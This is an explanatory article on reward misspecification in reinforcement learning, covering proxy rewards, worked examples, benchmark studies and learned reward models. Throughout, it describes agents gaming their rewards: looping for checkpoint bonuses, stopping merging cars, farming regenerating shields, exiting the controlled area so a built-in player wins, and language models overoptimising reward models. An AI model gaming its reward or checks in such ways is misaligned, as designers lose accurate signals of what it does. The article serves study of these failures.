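# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning and methods that combine learned and hand-specified rewards

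## Rewards, proxies and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, control simulated robots and regulate simulated traffic, and more recently to tune language models. In every case, someone has to supply the reward, which is meant to represent what the designers want but usually does so only roughly. For example, a video game's score stands for playing well, and clicks on a website stand for whether visitors are glad they came. With enough training, an agent can become very good at earning the reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted.

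### States, actions and return

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each available action in every state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

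The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite, as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. The environment and the policy can both be random, so we compare policies by their expected return $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$.

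There is a second way to write the same quantity, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, rely on throughout:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$F^{\pi}(s,a)$, also called the occupancy measure, is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. In the formula, the designers supply $R$ and the agent's behaviour determines $F^{\pi}$, so training with a fixed reward changes only $F^{\pi}$.

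### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward $r$ expresses what the designers want, but it is usually unobservable outside benchmarks. The proxy reward $\hat r$, defined on the same environment, is the one the agent trains on. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers accept a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise. Their example is a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but settle for click-through rates or watch time.

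A difference between the two functions need not matter. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and leaves the best policy where it was, and an error about a state that no sensible policy visits may do no harm either. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore define misspecification by its effect on the best policy. Write $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the policy that is optimal under the proxy and $\pi^*_r$ for the one that is optimal under the true reward. The proxy is misspecified if

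$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

The comparison is between the true reward an agent would earn by optimising the proxy perfectly and the highest true reward it could have earned, where the true reward represents what the designers want.

### A race-track example

Suppose the designers want a car to finish a race. Finishing pays 10, takes 20 steps and ends the episode. To encourage driving they add a bonus of 1 for passing a checkpoint, which lies on a side loop. The car can collect the bonus every 5 steps for ever, and the route to the finish passes no checkpoint. The discount factor is 0.99. Driving straight to the finish is then worth

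$$10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2$$

and circling through the checkpoint is worth

$$0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} + \dots = \frac{0.99^{5}}{1-0.99^{5}} \approx 19.4$$

The optimal agent circles forever and never finishes, because each lap brings the car back to the same choice with the same rewards. If the true reward gives 10 for finishing and nothing for checkpoints, the best available policy earns 8.2 and the looping policy earns 0.

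The looping policy has a higher return than the finishing policy, even though the reward at the finish is ten times the reward at the checkpoint. A designer who compares only the two rewards could easily miss this, but the occupancy measure shows it. The looping policy has a discounted visit count of 19.4 at the checkpoint, about 24 times the finishing policy's count of 0.82 at the line, which more than offsets the tenfold difference in reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think many real cases arise this way, from people misjudging how small rewards accumulate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which a boat in the game CoastRunners circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of completing the course.

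The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. Finishing would be the better choice if the checkpoint bonus were below about 0.42. It would also be slightly better with a discount factor of 0.95, at which finishing is worth 3.58 and looping 3.42. The same reward function is misspecified at one discount factor and passes the test at another, so nobody can certify a reward function without knowing the environment and discount factor it will be used with.

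The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering. Applied to policies, this definition makes the race-track reward misspecified even at a discount of 0.95, since it still ranks endless looping (3.42) above a slow drive that takes 40 steps to finish (1.29). The narrower definition concerns only the top of the ranking, but the rest matters too because training in practice often stops well short of an optimum. An agent that has only learned to finish slowly could still improve its score by switching to the loop.

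### Misspecification and reward hacking

Misspecification is a property of a reward, while reward hacking is behaviour in which an agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. The race-track reward was misspecified before any agent was trained on it. A weak learner that never discovered the loop and drove to the finish would not be reward hacking, and designers who watched it might well conclude that their reward was fine.

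This gap arose in experiments by Pan and colleagues, who designed nine proxies to differ from the true reward, across simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control and one Atari game. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. Pan and colleagues call all nine proxies misspecified, which is a looser definition than the inequality above. We cannot tell from training runs whether the other four satisfy the inequality, because nobody knows whether the trained agents were optimal.

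Reward hacking is also called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute it to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss.

Bad behaviour does not prove that the reward is bad. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on a teaching tool, compares two cases that show this. In the first, set in a small grid world with pits, the paper raises the reward for falling into a pit to +20, above the threshold of 7.774 at which the pit becomes the best destination. The computed optimal policy headed for the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 10 runs, so the reward was misspecified. In the second case, the behaviour looked identical but was not optimal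 under the written reward, and the paper acknowledges that it was first mistaken for reward hacking. Comparing the behaviour with the computed optimal policy distinguished the two cases, but computing that policy is quick only in small environments like this grid and infeasible in most environments of practical interest.

Both misspecification and reward hacking differ from goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected negative reward throughout.

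### Rewards that people write

A hand-specified reward is a formula or a program. Typically it is a weighted sum of features:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s,a)$$

The features $\phi_i$ are quantities that the designers can measure, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each feature counts relative to the others. A designer can omit a feature or set a weight badly. In one of Pan and colleagues' pandemic simulations, the proxy combines the number of infections with the severity of social-distancing rules but omits political cost, which the true reward includes. The race track is an example of a badly set weight. For language models, the hand-specified part is often a verifier, a program that checks an answer and returns pass or fail.

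Once written, such a reward needs no human judgement. The computer can evaluate it at each of several million steps with very little computation, and anyone can read it. But it is hard to get right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the normal practice as trial and error, in which the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, sees what it does, edits the reward and starts again.

### Rewards that people teach

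Krakovna and colleagues observe that it is often easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify it. Designers of a learned reward, or reward model, therefore collect human judgements and fit a function, usually a neural network, to them.

The most common kind of judgement is the preference comparison. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and picks the better one. Let $\hat r(\tau)$ be the total reward that the model assigns to a piece of behaviour. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952, turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first:

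$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat r(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat r(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2))}}$$

Equal totals give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of collected comparisons:

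$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)\in \mathcal D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\Big]$$

If the person chose $\tau_1$, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. In a tie, both are $1/2$. The loss is large when the model gave the person's choice a low probability.

In the race track example, someone who sees both drives and wants the race finished will pick the one that finishes. The written reward gives that drive a discounted total of 8.2 and the looping drive 19.4, so the formula gives the person's choice a probability of roughly 1 in 75,000. The loss is about 11.2, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This single comparison is strong evidence that the written reward ranks the two drives wrongly. But because the formula uses only the difference between the totals, the comparison doesn't show whether the looping drive should get less reward or the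 finishing drive more.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this scheme to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the agent acts and trains on the current reward model, people compare pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which caps the predicted probability that a person prefers either clip at 95%.

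Contractors compared clips lasting one or two seconds, and a typical comparison took them three to five seconds. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the real reward. Atari games took 5,500 labels each, and the results were less consistent. The agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert. On the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of learner trained on the game's own score, apparently because the labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

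Demonstrations are the other main source of data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that performance would be a good policy. The agent then trains on the inferred reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that preference learning seeks the same hidden reward function from different evidence. Demonstrations alone do not determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, so the algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the candidates. Demonstrations also require a person who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which few people could steer but many could judge. Designers can also combine the two kinds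 of data, as in the system described in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which starts with demonstrations and gathers preferences during training.

### Why combine them

A hand-specified reward takes little work to produce, but it has loopholes. A learned reward reflects people's judgements, including ones that nobody knows how to write as a formula, but training it requires labels.

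The cost of labels depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, close to what they paid for computing. But those labels were quick judgements of Atari clips by people with no special training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who are concerned with pandemic policy and clinical decisions, consider the large preference datasets used by standard methods often prohibitively expensive. That seems right for such tasks, where a comparison may cover weeks of simulated events and require an expert.

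Learned rewards also have errors, which careful labelling does not remove. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. A program generated the labels from the true score, so there were no human mistakes. On Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the game, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies.

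The case for combining learned and hand-specified rewards assumes that the hand-specified reward is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a proxy can lead to a terrible policy even when it needs correcting on only a few transitions. On the race track, the hand-specified reward is right about the finish line and wrong about one checkpoint. Learning a reward from scratch would require labels to establish that finishing is good, which the hand-specified reward already captures.

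## How hand-written rewards go wrong

Pan and colleagues sort the errors in hand-specified rewards into three kinds. In a misweighting, the designer includes the right quantities but gets their relative importance wrong. In an ontological misspecification, the designer uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of travel time. In a scope misspecification, the designer measures over too small an area or too short a period. In their example, a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because sensors everywhere would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

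### Nine proxies in four environments

The nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested include errors of all three kinds.

In the traffic simulations, the agent controls a few cars among a larger number of simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets its cars' acceleration. One road network has an on-ramp that joins a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. In the pandemic simulation, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, the agent receives daily test results and raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing on a five-level scale. In the blood-glucose simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, using four hours of noisy readings and past doses. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane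 over a river using only the screen image.

| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
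| Pandemic | Penalty on health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Quantity | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

Three of the four proxies that rewarded the wrong quantity lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four that used the wrong weights. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to support a general rule, and a designer can make the error in the weights as large as they like.

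### More capable agents did worse

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions because agents above a certain size behaved qualitatively differently from smaller ones.

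The clearest example is a highway merge task that uses average velocity as the proxy. Small networks learned to slow the highway cars slightly so that others could merge. Large networks learned to stop the merging cars on the ramp, which can raise the average velocity. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the last car merges and all 20 drive at 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If it stops and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.5, but the stopped car never arrives and the average commute time rises.

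When the training reward in the pandemic simulation left out political cost, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Some readers may well prefer that policy. It counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward, reasoning that restrictions without visible infections may cause unrest.

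The glucose result depends on a similar choice. The proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. In the same simulation, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses expected patient cost, Pan and colleagues' true reward, as the proxy. Neither choice is a mistake, but researchers also write a benchmark's true reward by hand.

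Pan and colleagues then tried three other measures of capability, each in one environment:

- **Training time**, in Riverraid. With too little weight on smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell as training continued.
- **Precision of action**, in traffic. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. With finer steps the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward dropped.
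- **Quality of observation**, in the pandemic simulation. More random testing gave the agent better information. Proxy reward showed no clear change and true reward fell slightly.

The Riverraid result seems to conflict with the table, which lists the same proxy as harmless. The table's classification is presumably based on network size, so a proxy can be harmless by one measure of capability but not by another. The other two results are weaker evidence that better optimisation causes the harm, because the agents did not get noticeably better at earning the proxy reward.

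### Correlation and detection

To check whether their proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues ran each trained agent 30 times and correlated its proxy and true rewards across the runs. The correlation was positive in most cases, including several where reward hacking occurred. It was lower late in training than early on, but still high. Only the highway merge with velocity as the proxy had a negative correlation.

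Yet velocity is a natural proxy to choose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examined the traffic simulation with cars that follow a standard model of human driving. Among these cars, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would have found nothing wrong. The relation broke down once an agent optimised speed, and the agent earned less true reward than the human-like drivers.

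Pan and colleagues also asked whether a program could detect bad policies without the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually a small or medium network with acceptable behaviour. The detector measured how differently the trusted and unknown policies would act in the states the unknown policy visited. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones.

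Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random problematic policy as more anomalous than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. A detector based on the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, scored 88.9% on misweighted traffic at the bottleneck but 52.7% on the velocity proxy at the merge and 45.2% on the pandemic. Another, which used the range of a different distance, scored 88.1% on the pandemic but 57.1% on the scope error.

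These figures are based on 10 to 23 policies per task. One traffic task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which gives 21 pairs to compare, so reversing a single pair changes the score by almost five points. Even with more data, distance from a trusted policy would not show whether a policy is better or worse.

Since then, researchers have mostly used the benchmark to test ways of training safely on a bad proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reuse the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations to test penalties for straying from a known policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the benchmark to test reward repair. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* again trains on the proxies alone and keeps the true rewards for evaluation.

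### Crash penalties in driving research

Pan and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, whereas Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for errors that other researchers had made by accident. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely, and recovered enough detail from nine to calculate returns.

The first test compares a car that drives half of its route and crashes with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

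The second test asks how often a car may crash before the reward function rates staying parked as equally good. Suppose a reward pays 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts $C$ points for a crash, with no discounting. Finishing earns 10, parking earns 0, and crashing halfway earns $5 - C$. If the car finishes with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking come out equal when

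$$10p + (1-p)(5 - C) = 0$$

For any $C$ above 5, this is exactly one crash every $C$ kilometres. With a penalty of 100, driving is worthwhile for a car that crashes every 100 kilometres, even though the penalty looks severe beside a reward of 1. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of a million.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, but it applies to the other eight.

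Small crash penalties have a practical justification, because an agent that is still learning crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. The reward at the end of training would then reflect the real trade-off.

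### Hints that pay more than once

The race-track bonus was a hint about how to reach the goal. Designers add such hints, a practice called reward shaping, because an untrained agent may never reach the real goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by retrieving an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they learn nothing if only victory is rewarded, so researchers commonly use the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

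Knox and colleagues found hints in 13 of the 19 driving papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the eight papers with hints that they studied closely, none separated the hints from the true reward, and only one discussed an undesirable effect. Its racing car failed to take the best line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

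Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on a benchmark in which a team of agents fights battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. He and his colleagues rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again. This earned them the same reward repeatedly, as with the checkpoint in the race track example.

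In a second account, a researcher named Whidden describes an agent playing Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching any screen image that differed enough from all those it had seen before. This got the agent out of the first room, but it then stopped in a part of the starting town where combinations of animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new images. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The fix was easy because anyone watching could see what the agent was doing.

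### Bugs and unstated rules

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. In the second case, the reward may describe the desired result well, but the environment allows a way to reach it that the designers never considered. For instance, some of the Riverraid agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which earned them a high reward for survival.

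Jakob Foerster recalls that in early experiments on the StarCraft benchmark without reward shaping, rewards rose steadily and the team believed the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over, and it was fairly good at winning. The researchers changed the boundary so that this could no longer happen.

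The researchers could also have added a penalty for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues say they would then have classified the case as a flawed reward, so the classification depends on which fix the researchers chose. Under the definition of misspecification by a reward's best policy, the reward was misspecified either way, because the researchers wanted their own agents to do the fighting. The distinction is still useful in practice, because closing a gap in a simulator may be simpler than finding the right size for a penalty.

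A rule can help define a task without being part of the reward, and removing the rule can show how much it contributed. For example, simulations of walking robots usually end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a value of zero was impossible. Without the rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

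### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers often find such problems through trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

Tuning a reward does catch errors. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest the designers had probably noticed any such loopholes and removed them by tuning. But tuning also fits the reward to the algorithm, settings and training time that the designer happens to be using.

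Booth and colleagues measured this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

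They first trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by true score. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Some of this difference is expected, because changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy, as it does on the race track.

A second comparison isolates the algorithm's effect better. It used 107 reward functions written by people, all of which had the right optimal policy, at least when food and water were close together. Rank correlations between pairs of the four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function produced 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes (about 46 per episode) with one algorithm and 107 with another. Each figure averages only ten agents, and noise pulls rank correlations towards zero. Thirty more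 runs of this extreme case also showed a large difference, though smaller than the original one.

This kind of overfitting is separate from misspecification, since the reward can describe the task correctly while the algorithm fails to learn from it. But a designer who sees the agent fail may replace a correct reward with a wrong one that trains better.

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people do the same task for an hour each. All had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward of 1 for each fed step, yet 97% of the participants added hints to it. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a function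 that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

The participants' remarks explain many of the errors. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks reasonable. An agent that keeps drinking reliably earns 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the walk there, and each step back to the water while still hungry then earns −1. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

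Checking how the reward function ranks whole behaviours would expose this error without any training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for this, which compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with those the reward function implies. The metric is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward program in place of a person. Eureka (2024) was an early system that did this. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system generates several candidate rewards, evaluates or refines them, and trains on the one it selects. This automates the designer's trial and error, so overfitting is an obvious worry.

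Wu and colleagues show that comparing candidate rewards at different points in training can give different results. They copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compare how well the copies do the task. On a simulated robot-arm task with a cabinet, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward full of hints, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. A system that compared candidates only at the start would tend to choose the reward full of hints.

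They therefore tried training briefly on the hints, then switching to the task reward. With hand-made candidates, this raised the peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163, averaged over eight runs. With one set of rewards written by a language model, the peak rose from 0.211 to 0.639, but with another set it rose only from 0.145 to 0.207. The researchers also chose the schedule on some runs and tested it on five others, but they reported the second set's result as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so the benefit there is uncertain. Every method succeeded on a second task and failed on a third.

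Wu and colleagues measured only success at the task, not reward hacking, so their results don't show whether language models write rewards with fewer loopholes than people do. A language model might well include a quantity that a designer forgot, such as political cost. But the program it writes can use only the quantities that the simulator exposes and runs in the same simulator with the same bugs. Someone also still has to define the measure of success that the system uses to choose among candidate rewards.

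### Penalising a known exploit

Once designers have seen an exploit, they can penalise it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies this repair on a grid of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy hid two units of dirt and delivered none.

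Osei then subtracted 2 from the training reward for each unit the agent hid, and another 2 if it still held a unit at the end of the episode. The new agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four units, and the final sensor reading was the same as before.

For this environment Osei proves that, over any episode,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, is under a rug or is still with the agent, so subtracting the cost once from the proxy gives exactly the number of deliveries. The repaired reward therefore contains the true reward, which Osei could write down because the environment has only two exploits and both were known. A designer who does not know all the exploits cannot write such a cost.

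The same equation guarantees that if a hard constraint keeps the agent's cost from ever exceeding $K$, deliveries are at least the proxy gain minus $K$ in every episode. Osei's experiments all use the penalty instead, which discourages the exploits without ruling them out. The guarantee would also hold for an agent that stood still, since its gain, cost and deliveries would all be zero.

The experiment used a single layout, and the second agent had other changes to its training as well as the penalty. It trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level despite the penalty. Osei reports no run with the demonstrations but without the penalty, so the contribution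 of each is unknown.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Osei describes the second agent as free of both exploits, but its reported cost was 1 with nothing hidden, so it finished the episode with a unit of dirt undelivered. For the first agent, the sensor reading rose by 3, from 20 clean cells to 23, but the accounting lists a gain of 2.

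## How learned rewards go wrong

Designers who learn a reward from people's judgements no longer have to foresee every exploit, but that reward is still a proxy. Many rewards may fit the data equally well, and people may not choose in the way the fitting procedure assumes. Training also takes the agent into situations that nobody compared, and optimisation pushes it towards the ones the reward model overrates.

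### Many rewards fit the same data

A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* points out that a clip worth 10 gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or to one worth 100. The difference matters when the agent has to take risks. Suppose it can either take 10 for certain or toss a coin, getting the better outcome if it wins and nothing if it loses. The toss is worth 5.5 on average if the better outcome is worth 11, and 50 if it is worth 100. An agent maximizing expected reward would therefore take the 10 in the first case and toss the coin in the second, even though both rewards fit every comparison of the three outcomes.

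The Bradley-Terry model can infer how much better one clip is than another from how often people disagree about the pair. But most labels in the Atari experiments came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so there was no disagreement to learn from. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agents never learned to resurface. The researchers attribute this partly to comparisons not showing how much more a rescue is worth than shooting enemies.

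Demonstrations are consistent with even more possible rewards. A driver who goes straight to the finish on the race track may be pursuing a reward for finishing or for staying on the main road. If a shortcut opened, only the first reward would favour taking it.

The same ambiguity affects language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained several reward models on the same data. Optimising a language model against one of them did not improve its score on another, so reward models trained on the same data can score the resulting behaviour differently.

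### People do not choose as the model assumes

The fitting procedure assumes that people compare clips by their total reward and make only random mistakes. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs of clips. Simulated mistakes at that rate did little damage in most of the nine games but significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative.

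Other errors were systematic. The researchers told the labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the labellers also tried to encourage behaviour that looked promising. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. The labellers were adding hints, much as programmers do, and the agents exploited some of them. In Beamrider the human labels worked better than the program's labels, probably because the hints happened to be good.

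Learning from demonstrations usually assumes that the demonstrator plays well. In some runs, a program labeled clips of human play as better than clips of the agent's play from when the agent had only learned to imitate the demonstrations. These labels helped in games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human player never used the trick of sending the ball behind the wall.

### A small average error can hide a bad policy

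A reward model with a low average error on its training data can still produce a terrible policy, because the average weights each error by how often the behaviour occurs in that data, and optimisation changes those frequencies. The following example, with three possible outputs, is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

| Output | Frequency before training | True reward | Learned reward |
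|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The learned reward is wrong only about C, so its average error is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. A policy that maximises it always produces C and earns a true reward of 0.4. The best policy earns 0.9, and the difference of 0.5 is called the regret. If C made up only one output in a million, the average error would be 0.0000006 and the regret would still be 0.5. A small average error, however small, cannot by itself guarantee low regret when nothing limits the optimisation.

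Weak optimisation of a flawed learned reward can raise the true reward even when stronger optimisation lowers it. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output $z$ by $e^{\hat r(z)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so that a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. The average true reward starts at 0.74. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it rises to 0.84, because most of the shift in probability is from B to A. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the policy produces C 86% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.47. The average learned reward rises throughout, from 0.76 to 0.90 to 0.99.

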